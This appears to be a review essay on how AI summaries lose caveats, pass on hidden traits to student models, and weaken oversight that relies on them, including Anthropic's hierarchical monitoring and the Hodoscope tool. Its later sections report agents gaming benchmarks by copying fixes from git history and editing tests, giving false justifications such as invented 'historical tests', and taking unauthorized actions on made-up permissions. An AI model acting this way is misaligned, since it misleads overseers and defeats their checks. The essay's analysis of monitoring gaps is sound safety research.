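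For news articles, Llama lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. In the hardest version, each round went through four languages and used two models. The original supported only about 5% of the claims in the text after ten rounds and about 4% after 100, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds. Reducing the randomness of the output helped a great deal, and stricter instructions also helped. At almost zero randomness, Llama's French chains lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady.

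### What a newer model passes on

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a task closer to summarization. They told Gemini 3 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, and repeated this on each output for 100 steps. The original text was an invented 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries, with 26 trackable details. On average, about nine survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the texts changed little.

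The city's name remained in every chain. Expressions of doubt, such as a councilman's view that costs were "likely to increase", typically disappeared after a single step. In another experiment, a text presented three views on how organizations should handle personal data, and on average fewer than one was still recognizable at the end. That count relied on keywords, so it may have missed views that had been reworded.

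Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 confidence scale and all ended near 4.4, so the tentative ones had become more confident and the confident ones more tentative.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a more one-sided change when five models rewrote single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a sentence's certainty as to lower it. When a Claude 4.5 model paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% had become more certain after one pass and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass.

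The two results may be compatible. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge, and a cautious sentence has more room to become more confident than to become more cautious. If models move all writing towards moderate confidence, careful writing will become overconfident. The measure is uncertain, however, because a language model judged which sentence in each pair was more confident, and people who judged the same pairs agreed only weakly with one another.

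### How long a caveat lasts

Suppose a summarizer keeps a caveat with probability 0.9 at each pass. If the passes are independent, the chance that it survives three of them is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. A loss that looks tolerable in one summary therefore removes more than a quarter of the caveats in three. The figure of 0.9 is not far-fetched. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents pass short notes along a chain, and a correct fact in one note was also in the next 87% to 89% of the time for the two strongest models.

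The assumption that the passes are independent is harder to defend, particularly when the same model does every pass. A caveat that survives the first pass probably does so because of some feature, such as its position or subject, that may also help it survive the second. The caveats left after the first pass are therefore mostly the kind the model tends to keep.

The table compares two summarizers that both keep 90% of caveats on the first pass. One keeps each caveat with probability 0.9. The other always keeps the same half and keeps each of the rest with probability 0.8.

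| Passes | All caveats alike | Two kinds of caveat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 76% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% |

The library story looks more like the right-hand column. Nearly nine of its details remained after 100 steps, but about a tenth of one detail would have remained if they had kept disappearing at the average rate of the first 20 steps.

When a model has stable preferences about what to keep, a long chain of summaries loses less than multiplying the share kept in each pass would suggest. But the losses are more systematic, because the model removes the same kind of caveat from every document. Using a different model for each pass might not help much, since newer and larger models tend to agree on what to keep.

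One round of summarizing can also make the next loss more likely. If the first summary shortens "the drug worked in adults under 40, but the trial was small" to "a small trial found that the drug worked", dropping one adjective from the next summary removes the caveat about the trial's size.

### Notes that agents leave for themselves

Repeated summarizing is already routine for AI agents. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's history grows too long, the model writes a summary, the software deletes most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, asked whether such summaries contain permissions or restrictions that the record does not support, and whether the agent's next instance acts on them.

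Chu built artificial office tasks, such as merging customer records or publishing a report, and kept a ledger of which actions were allowed, were forbidden or needed approval. The successor saw only its general instructions and the summary. A program flagged suspicious sentences in the summaries, and two instances of Claude Opus 5.5 read the flagged summaries without knowing which model had written them.

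| Model | Unsupported restrictions | Unsupported permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |

These are shares of all readable summaries, and they may be too low because nobody read the summaries the program did not flag. Both models are small, but three larger ones had broadly similar or lower rates, from 0.3% to 1.7% for restrictions and from 0% to 0.9% for permissions.

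Many of the restrictions came from a real refusal. In one case, the system rejected an agent's request to publish release notes to the wrong place. The summary then included an instruction for the successor to get approval before publishing the notes, although publishing them in the right place needed none. False permissions often came from an approval that someone had later withdrawn. One summary included Ben Mehta's approval for renaming a folder but left out that he had changed his mind two steps later.

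To find out whether the unsupported sentences mattered, Chu restored each task to the moment of the summary and reran the successor four times under each of four conditions. The first used the original summary, the second replaced the unsupported sentences with neutral filler, the third changed other sentences as a control, and the fourth gave the successor the full history. For restrictions, the table shows how often the successor asked for confirmation, and for permissions, how often it did something unauthorized.

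| Test | Original summary | Unsupported sentences replaced | Other sentences changed | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions, planned test | 85% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Restrictions, follow-up | 78% | 68% | 79% | 35% |
| Permissions, two sets combined | 20% | 6% | 21% | 0% |
| Permissions, later set | 35% | 23% | 25% | 8% |

In the planned test, the difference for restrictions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). The follow-up result was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but Chu calls the effect fragile because it came mostly from one model and a few tasks. Removing a false restriction may do little if the successor still hasn't been told where it is allowed to publish. When Chu added the true permission to the summaries from the planned test, the share of runs with a request fell to 29%.

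The evidence on false permissions is stronger but still limited. In the two combined sets, removing the false permission reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs, while the control edit made no difference. However, Chu decided to combine the sets only after seeing the results. In the later, smaller set, changing other sentences reduced unauthorized actions almost as much as removing the false permission did.

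Chu then looked for the source of the invented restrictions. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had connected the action with approval in its earlier reasoning, often as a guess. The agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one stating that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it.

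The share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. The agents asked for approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence was true in these tasks because the rules or the request named every required approval. In a company with unwritten rules, the sentence could stop an agent from asking for an approval it needs.

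Chu cites reports that OpenAI has encountered the problem in its own training runs. In one case, a successor followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented. In others, summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data.

### Purposes, readers and a way back to the source

Most chain experiments don't tell the model what its summary is for, and don't have anyone read the final text. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for "the important parts" without specifying what the next agent would do with them. Losing a vote count may not matter to someone who wants to know which library will close for repairs, so counting lost details doesn't show how many of the losses matter to a reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara did show the final texts to people, who rated them as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts. This tested what readers took in, but not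 what they would decide based on the texts.

Most real systems, including those that monitor AI use by summarizing summaries, use far fewer than a hundred passes. But so much of the loss comes in the early passes that even a short chain of summaries may lose a lot.

The largest difference is that a real system can keep the source and consult it again. Liu measured how much this helps in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In the basic chain, each of eight agents played one round, then left a 300-character note for the next agent, based on that round and the note it had inherited. In another version, the notes were just as short, but their writers could read the records of all earlier rounds.

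On the ten games where relying on notes hurt GPT-6.1 Sol most, its average score in the later rounds was 1.65 out of 5 with the basic chain and 3.47 when the note writers could see the records. A single agent that remembered every round scored 4.24. Access to the records therefore recovered about 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for a weaker model. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note or keep a structured list of what it had confirmed helped much less.

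These agents had to work out the rules as well as pass them on, which is harder than relaying a finished report. An observation that seemed pointless in the second round might explain something in the sixth, but by then the agents had dropped it from their notes. An investigator who reads a chain of summaries has the same problem, because later events may make a detail important in a way the first summarizer could not have foreseen.

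## Traces of the summarizer that checks of meaning do not find

Someone who compares a text closely enough with its source can find an added claim, a lost caveat or a loaded word, because each changes the meaning. But there are usually many ways to say the same thing, and the wording a model produces depends on its weights and its prompt. That wording can carry information about the model even when the meaning is right. A person is unlikely to notice, but another model trained on the text may acquire some of the first model's traits.

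In subliminal learning, a term from a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud and colleagues, one model passes a trait to another through text that doesn't refer to the trait. Cloud and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than an untrained copy did, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Teachers that Cloud and colleagues had trained to behave badly also passed on bad behaviour through numbers. A reader can't find these traits in the teacher's output, whereas a model's favouritism towards its own developer is visible in its answers.

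### Faithful paraphrases from a model that loves dolphins

Random numbers have no meaning to preserve, so Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences:

1. Claude wrote 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects.
2. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. Its system prompt told it to love a certain animal and to imbue its answers with that love. The request itself demanded a faithful paraphrase and added "You are a lens, not a filter".
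3. Another model scored the fidelity of each paraphrase from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything that scored 0.95 or less. They also discarded paraphrases with words linked to the animal, which for dolphins included "ocean" and "swim".
4. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, each paired with its request.
5. They asked this student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

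A second student was trained on paraphrases by a neutral teacher with no system prompt. The table shows how often each model named the animal. The gain is the difference between the two students' rates, calculated before rounding.

| Animal | Before training | Neutral teacher | Animal-loving teacher | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 |
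| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 |

The gain for owls is larger than the gains for elephants and wolves, but it isn't statistically significant because it varied more from question to question. The gains for elephants and wolves are significant but not very convincing, because the significance test accounts for variation between questions but not between repeated training runs, and the neutral teacher's paraphrases alone raised the preference for elephants by 2.8 points. The evidence for an effect therefore comes mainly from the gains for dolphins and eagles.

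For dolphins and eagles, the researchers also had the teacher paraphrase insults, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The students' preference for the insulted animal still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Frequent mentions alone don't explain the increase, because a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect.

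The teacher that loves dolphins occasionally softened the insults, but this seems to have happened too rarely to explain a gain of 18 points. One paraphrase changed dolphins "competing violently for mates" to "passionately vying" for them. When a newer model rechecked the fidelity of the accepted paraphrases, it rejected only about 2% of them, and only 0.3% of those about dolphins had softened or reversed the insult.

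A slight tilt in vocabulary across thousands of sentences is harder to rule out, because the judges scored one paraphrase at a time and no human checked the paraphrases for fidelity. The words that appeared in the dolphin lover's paraphrases but never in the neutral teacher's include "coastline", which the list of banned words had missed. But they also include "carbs" and "detergents", so "coastline" could easily be there by chance.

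Nearly all these paraphrases would pass the no-addition, fair-coverage and same-decision tests. Strictly speaking, they fail the independence test, because the probability of a given wording depends on whether the teacher loves dolphins, but this makes no difference to someone who only wants to know how microscopes work.

### The same effect with news summaries

Summarizing gives a model more choices than paraphrasing does, and there is now evidence that summaries can also transmit a preference to a model trained on them. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, each with a preference for a particular animal, summarize news stories in three or four bullet points. The researchers left out articles that mentioned the animal, and used a word search and GPT-4.1 to remove summaries that referred to it,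 even subtly. A student model trained on 10,000 summaries from a teacher with a preference for whales named the whale in nearly 100% of its answers. Summaries from a teacher with a preference for giraffes had no effect.

These summaries went through a weaker check than the paraphrases. The filters looked for references to the animal but did not test whether each summary was faithful to its article. A teacher with a preference for whales might have emphasized different facts or written more warmly, and the student could have picked up the preference from those differences. The experiment shows that removing mentions of a trait from summaries doesn't reliably stop its transmission, but not whether strictly faithful summaries would also have transmitted it.

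### One direction in the model's activity

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to them, known as a steering vector, can push the model towards a topic or a mood. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that telling a teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that the student learns to reproduce it. They measured two vectors:

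v(teacher) = average of [activations when told to love the animal − activations when not told]

v(student) = average of [activations after training − activations before training]

Both averages run over the same prompts, which have nothing to do with the animal. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine rose steadily while the student trained, but stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on a neutral teacher's output.

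To test whether the vectors cause the effect, Blank and colleagues manipulated them. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model strengthened its preference. Resetting the trained student's activity along this one direction removed more than half of the preference. When they removed the teacher's vector during generation, the teacher's output transmitted almost none of the preference. Most of this work used number sequences, but they found the same pattern with paraphrases written by a teacher that preferred tigers.

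This would explain how text about microscopes can transmit a tendency to talk about dolphins. A vector that produces this tendency also affects the model's other choices, such as which of two synonyms it uses. Training rewards the student for making the teacher's choices more probable. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, it can make many of those choices more probable at once by acquiring the same vector, which also makes it talk about dolphins.

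A small share of the text can carry the traces. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that the trait can typically be transmitted through about 5% to 18% of tokens, those where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. Some of the signal may simply be how often certain tokens appear. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), artificial sequences built from the teacher's number frequencies retained 40% to 92% of the effect in one very small model, but only 5% to 36% in a larger one.

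Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the single-vector explanation is incomplete, because the vector doesn't account for the whole preference. The explanation also predicted some failures of transmission that other experiments overcame. Steering could not make Qwen2.5-7B prefer frogs or rabbits, and neither could training on number sequences. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later transmitted both preferences to the same model by adjusting how it was trained. Giraffes are a similar case, because lists of human names written by a giraffe-loving teacher did transmit the preference in experiments by Egan and colleagues.

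### Students built on a different model

If the traces are side effects peculiar to one model, they should have little effect on a student that started from different weights. Most of the evidence supports this. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million number sequences, generated by a cat-loving Qwen model. The student built on Qwen named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student built on Meta's Llama did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training, so the transfer was weak but not zero.

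*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar gap for a skill. A teacher model that was good at counting letters answered ordinary requests that involved no counting. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student built on the same model by as much as 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student built on a different company's model reached only 9.5%, about the same as a control's 9.3%. That student could still learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

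Ordinary prose sometimes transmits preferences between unrelated models, but the cause there seems to be meaning that the filters missed. In one dataset, a teacher model that preferred Catholicism had answered everyday requests, and filters had removed references to the religion. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 still contained a word like "grace" or "reverence". When the researchers generated new answers and filtered them with a stronger model, students trained on them named Catholicism about half as often, though the researchers ran this test only once. A fixed list of suspicious words wouldn't solve the problem, because the words that reveal a bias seem to depend on which model wrote the text, according to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026).

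A better check of meaning can therefore reduce transfer between different models. It may do much less when the teacher and the student share a base model, the case Gisler and colleagues tested.

### When summaries become training data

None of these studies tested people. Nobody has shown that reading paraphrases by a model with a preference for dolphins makes a person fonder of dolphins, and the proposed mechanism gives no reason to expect it, since a human reader doesn't share the model's weights.

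The effect matters when developers train models on summaries that other models wrote. Suppose a company has its model summarize a million customer calls, then trains the next version, built on the same base model, to imitate those summaries. If the old model had an unwanted trait, the new one might inherit it even if every summary was accurate. Bad behaviour has passed between models through number sequences, but Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases only with harmless preferences for animals such as dolphins. They leave open whether harmful traits pass as easily through faithful paraphrases.

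Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts or mixing the output of several teachers suppresses most transmission. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, diluting a biased teacher's answers with ordinary ones also weakened transmission, and small shares of biased answers had no measurable effect. Summaries scattered across the web, written by many models for many purposes, are therefore probably less risky than one large collection written by a single model with a single prompt.

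The training method also strongly affects whether a student picks up its teacher's preference. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat 3% of the time when they adjusted all its weights, and 87% of the time when they used the smallest version of LoRA, a popular and cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. With 500,000 sequences, adjusting all the weights also transmitted the preference strongly. A developer who finds nothing wrong with one student therefore can't conclude that the same data will be safe in another training run.

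The risk remains when a model selects extracts or assigns scores instead of writing text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used a model to select the examples in an existing collection that best matched a prompt describing flattery or harmful behaviour. Students trained on those examples acquired the trait, including students built on other models. The selection was deliberate, so an ordinary extractor would presumably leave a weaker trace. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained a student only on its own outputs, which a judge model scored. The student still acquired the judge's hidden trait through the scores alone.

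The trace can be detected in a large enough collection, even when no single text gives it away. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt s that best explains a whole set of outputs y, given the requests x, by minimizing

average of −log P(y | x, s)

In theory, the teacher's actual prompt gives the lowest value. The search program can only approximate it, but in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences it produced a prompt that named the right animal. For one cat-loving teacher, the recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The program also recovered traits from some collections that had not changed the student, so a developer could use it before training. The program needs access to the model's weights, and each collection in the main test held 10,000 outputs, far more than someone with a single summary has.

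## Oversight that relies on summaries

People who oversee AI systems read summaries because the records are too long and too numerous to read in full. When an AI agent operates a computer, one interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Suppose a company has a million records that average 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, so reading every record once would take nearly 400 people a full year. About eight people could read 200-word summaries of all the records in the same time.

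### From book summaries to usage reports

OpenAI tested summaries of summaries on books before AI companies used the method for monitoring. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. They wanted people to be able to supervise models on tasks too large to check directly. A rater could compare one section with its summary in minutes, without reading the rest of the book. People who had read the books gave only about 5% of the summaries a score of 6 out of 7, roughly the average for a human-written summary.

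Anthropic uses the same structure, which it calls hierarchical summarization, to look for misuse. It first applied the method to a feature from October 2024 that lets its model Claude operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a post on the company's research blog from February 2025, describe these steps:

1. Claude condenses each interaction, meaning everything in the prompt and the model's response, to a few hundred tokens. This structured summary covers the user's intent, any effects on the real world, and details such as the language.
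2. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, go into a single prompt. Claude turns them into a usage report, which breaks down what the user did, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The prompt also defines several levels of harm, with examples, and Claude assigns one. This grade determines which reports go to a human reviewer.
4. The reviewer reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of interactions. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

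The more traditional method is a classifier that scores each interaction for harm. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a click farm, a business that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single request to click a button could come from someone testing a website, but hundreds of similar requests from one user are suspicious. A usage report can reveal this pattern, but only if the first summaries keep the details that connect the requests, such as which adverts the agent clicked. If they all describe the activity as "website testing", the second step can't detect the pattern.

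The prompt also tells Claude to flag openly harmful use that its specification of harms doesn't describe. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the specification didn't explicitly cover. This is good evidence that the specification doesn't strictly limit what the summarizer reports. But explosives are plainly dangerous, and a summarizer may do worse with misuse that looks like ordinary work.

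Anthropic also has a system called Clio, which summarizes interactions and groups similar ones to find patterns across many users, whereas hierarchical summarization looks at individual users in depth. Clio drops very small groups to protect privacy, so it is better suited to finding common patterns than a single dangerous account. Privacy also limits the alternatives to summaries, because many users would object if staff read their conversations without any sign of misuse. Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as strictly as access to the originals.

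Sumers and colleagues called their work early research and were already extending it to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The models and prompts have probably changed since then. Anthropic keeps the exact prompt for the first step secret to make the summarizer harder to attack. Outsiders therefore can't test how that prompt affects what the summaries include.

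### What a score of 98% supports

The whole system depends on the summaries of single interactions, so Anthropic's staff compared some of them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the full records. They rated each summary for accuracy (it contained nothing made up) and completeness (it captured everything important). They found 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough, counting those with minor deficiencies in both figures.

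These ratings correspond closely to the no-addition and fair-coverage tests and relate to a stated purpose, so they are more useful than a general quality score. But a high overall score is weak evidence about harmful records if those are rare.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 records are harmful, and staff check the summaries of 500 records chosen at random. The expected number of harmful records in the sample is

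500 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.05

and the chance that the sample contains none is

(1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

In about 19 of 20 such checks, the staff would therefore rate only summaries of harmless records. A summarizer could omit the crucial detail from all 100 harmful records and still produce complete summaries of 99.99% of the records. The staff would need to sample about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful record.

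It is also risky to assume that a summarizer does as well on harmful records as on ordinary ones. It might do better, since a request for explosives stands out, or worse, if training has made it likely to avoid disturbing subjects. Such avoidance is one possible reason a model left a woman's account of childhood abuse out of the summary of her interview.

Anthropic's sample was more informative than a random one because it included red-team cases, in which people deliberately try to misuse a system. However, Sumers and colleagues combine these cases with real use in a single score and do not report how many of each the sample contained.

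| Summaries that are complete enough | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 441 of 450 | 450 of 450 |
| Red-team records | 49 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| All records | 98% | 98% |

The second summarizer fails on one in five of the records that matter most, but its overall score is the same. Even a perfect result on 50 red-team records would leave some doubt, because a summarizer that fails on 5.8% of such records has a 5% chance of getting all 50 right. Red teams also test only the kinds of misuse they have thought of.

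The longest records shrink to roughly a thousandth of their length. In the experiment with company filings, summaries about 4% as long as the source changed nearly a third of the decisions. The two tasks differ too much to compare directly, especially since Anthropic's prompt specifies what to look for. But the raters only judged whether each summary contained enough to determine harm, which is weaker evidence than testing whether the summary and the full record lead to the same decision.

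### Users whose reports look harmless

A usage report is harder to check than a summary of one interaction because it draws conclusions about hundreds of them. It can lose details when the interactions are summarized or when conclusions are drawn from those summaries. When a report suggested misuse, reviewers at Anthropic checked it against the underlying records, and Sumers and colleagues write that the reports proved highly reliable.

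This procedure is good at finding false alarms but much weaker at finding missed cases, since reviewers have no reason to open the records behind a report that looks harmless. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 users are misusing the system, and the reports flag 12 users, 10 of them correctly. Reviewers would find that 10 of the 12 cases were real, a precision of 83%. They would not see the other 10 offenders, so they would not know that recall is only 50%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It also arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients whose first test was positive.

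Anthropic has some protection against this, because its classifiers provide a second way to find misuse and staff can check whether the reports flag known red-teamers. Sumers and colleagues measured precision and recall for the harm grades, but against judgments from this review process.

The bias also affects what Anthropic can conclude about misuse in general. Apart from known red-teamers, the most harmful activity Sumers and colleagues had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They took the monitoring results as evidence that the existing protections were largely effective. Serious misuse may have been rare, but the results would look the same if the summaries had missed it.

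Within a flagged account, the reviewer depends heavily on the report's citations. If 3 of a user's 300 interactions are harmful, a random sample of 20 will include at least one only about 19% of the time. The reviewer is therefore more likely to find the evidence by following the citations than by sampling at random, but the summarizer chose which interactions to cite.

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the method by giving agents 52 computer tasks known to be malicious, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs, and having other models monitor the agents' actions. The monitors typically detected 65% to 85% of the tasks. Hierarchical summarization improved detection by up to 13%, and it helped the newer of two Claude monitors more than the older one. Tian and colleagues still consider the monitoring too unreliable to use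 alone.

This is evidence in favour of summaries. A single command to copy pictures into a folder looks harmless, so a monitor that judges one command at a time may do better with an overview of the whole task. A summary may help these monitors because they are imperfect readers. An ideal reader would never decide better from a summary than from the full record.

The evidence is thin, though. The comparison used one agent, which attempted each task once, and 13% of 52 tasks is only about seven. Every task was malicious and the measure counts only the tasks a monitor detects, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. A company, by contrast, has to find a few harmful records among many ordinary ones.

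### Grouping actions by their apparent motive

A monitor told what to look for may not recognize a new kind of misbehaviour. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that tests whether agents can fix software bugs. Some agents used the command `git log` to look up the correct fix in the project's history. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it described the command as "a routine investigation step". It flagged the action as a problem after the researchers explained the trick.

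This was a single test, and the judge saw the original action rather than a summary of it. But a summarizer that makes the same mistake will either omit the action or describe it as routine, and a reviewer who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice.

Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, uses summaries without asking a model what is suspicious. It splits each agent's record into single actions, and GPT-5.2 describes each action in two lines of about ten words. The tool then converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and uses them to place the actions on a map, with similar descriptions close together. To find what is distinctive about one group of actions, such as those of a particular model, it calculates

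Δ(p) = density of the group at point p − average density of the other groups at p

and colours the map accordingly. A reviewer looks for areas where one group is unusually common, clicks on a few points and reads the original actions.

With this method, Zhong and colleagues found a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that someone has removed. The removed code was still in the project's history, and agents were copying it from there. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

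The summaries made the search faster. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to inspect, on average, to reach the first clear case of cheating. A case counted as clear if it met a fixed criterion, such as an edit to a test file.

| Order of inspection | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

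The original actions are full of file names and other details that differ between projects, so without summaries the map tends to group actions by project. The prompt therefore tells GPT-5.2 to leave such details out. The resulting summaries are very poor by the standards of the fair-coverage test but good for sorting.

The second line of each description raises a different problem. The prompt asks for the agent's "inferred motivation", starting with the word "For", but a log seldom records why an agent acted, so the source may not support this line. For line 5 of the server log, a summarizer could write "Deleted a batch of files / For freeing disk space" or "Deleted a small batch of files / For avoiding an approval rule". Both are plausible, but they would give a reviewer opposite impressions of the agent. GPT-5.2 would probably write something like the first, because its input consists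 of one action and the computer's response and would not include line 2, where the agent read the rule.

If a summary in Hodoscope gives the wrong motive for an action, the damage is limited because a reviewer can click on the point and read the original action. The error could still put the action in a part of the map where nobody clicks. It would do more harm in a usage report, where a reviewer might accept it as a finding. Anthropic's summaries also describe the user's intent. A monitoring system can't easily leave out such inferences, because intent often distinguishes misuse from legitimate work.

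Hodoscope has limited ability to find rare misbehaviour. The cheating in the table made up 17.3%, 1.1% and 3.3% of the actions in the groups that Zhong and colleagues examined. Even the lowest of these rates is over 100 times the rate of harmful records in the example of 100 in a million. Zhong and colleagues note that behaviour that appears in only one run may not form a visible cluster. The tool also works less well if all groups misbehave equally often.

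Zhong and colleagues also gave ordinary monitors six examples of cheating found with the tool. With 5% false alarms allowed, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36.3% to 43.7%, but that of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, fell from 86.0% to 58.0%. The examples may have led the stronger monitor to look mainly for similar cheating. Anthropic's prompt also contains examples of harmful behaviour, and it is worth testing whether they narrow what a newer Claude reports.

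### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of deception or bias. For some commercial models, outsiders usually see only a summary of this reasoning. Betley and colleagues obtained some of the raw reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and compared it with summarized reasoning on the same tasks.

One task was the estimate of giraffe spots with a donation at stake. In another, a user considering an investment in Anthropic asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and Claude models gave lower probabilities than when the user was considering one in OpenAI.

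| Share of reasoning texts | Raw | Summarized |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates: clear signs of suspecting a test | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Estimates: weak signs of suspecting a test | 53% | 29% |
| AI bubble: claims that the answer is unbiased | 39.1% | 24.7% |

The first row matters most for safety testing. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, so researchers look for such suspicions when deciding how far to trust a result. Someone who had only the summaries would have found about half as many clear cases. In a third task, where the model had to choose at random between two activities, the caveat that a model can't choose truly at random appeared less often in the summaries. Betley and colleagues presume that the summarizer sometimes left it out.

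In the estimation task, some summaries also seemed to contain an admission that the donation had influenced the answer. The raw reasoning never contained such an admission and almost always contained a denial. Betley and colleagues suggest that a summary can connect two statements that the original leaves separate.

One of their raw examples shows how this could happen. The good cause would get the money if the estimate exceeded 30 million spots. Claude multiplied 117,000 giraffes by 250 spots, got 29.25 million, noted that this was close to the threshold and began to reconsider. It settled on 300 spots per giraffe, which gives about 35 million, and reminded itself to ignore the bet. A summary that reported only the reminder would be accurate but misleading. Saying that Claude raised its estimate to get past the threshold would add a motive that isn't in the text, though it might give the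 reader a more accurate picture, since the model's estimates favour the good cause over many runs.

The comparison covers only one model, and the raw and summarized texts came from separate runs. It therefore shows how often certain statements appear in each kind of text, but not how summarization changed any particular passage. In a fourth task, about the future of AI research, the two kinds of text gave similar results, so no simple correction would convert figures from summaries into figures for the raw reasoning.

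Even the raw text is an account of the model's reasoning, and it can omit what drove the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from a model's internal computation, through its written reasoning and its answer, to a monitor's verdict. Evidence about one link does not establish the others. The paper proposes that anyone making a claim about oversight should specify which property they looked for, what level of access they had and which text they examined. By this standard, "we found no sign that the model suspected a test" is incomplete if the researchers read only summaries.

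### Agents' reports on their own work

When an agent finishes a long task, it usually writes a report, and a busy user may read nothing else. In that case, the user is reviewing the agent's work using only the agent's own summary of it.

Suppose a company asks an agent to invent a training method as good as its researchers' unpublished one. The agent achieves a small part of the human method's gain and reports this as a success. The company can detect the exaggeration by measuring the agent's gain and comparing it with the human method's. A manager who delegates an open research question has no known result to compare against, and so depends much more on the agent's write-up.

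Agents also explain individual actions, and these explanations range from candid to false. Zhong and colleagues print several from GPT-5, working on coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly. In one case, the model wrote openly that it had added code to satisfy a test's peculiar expectation. In another, a comment justified a similar change by referring to "historical tests" that did not exist. A reviewer who relied on these explanations would have caught the first case and might well have approved the second.

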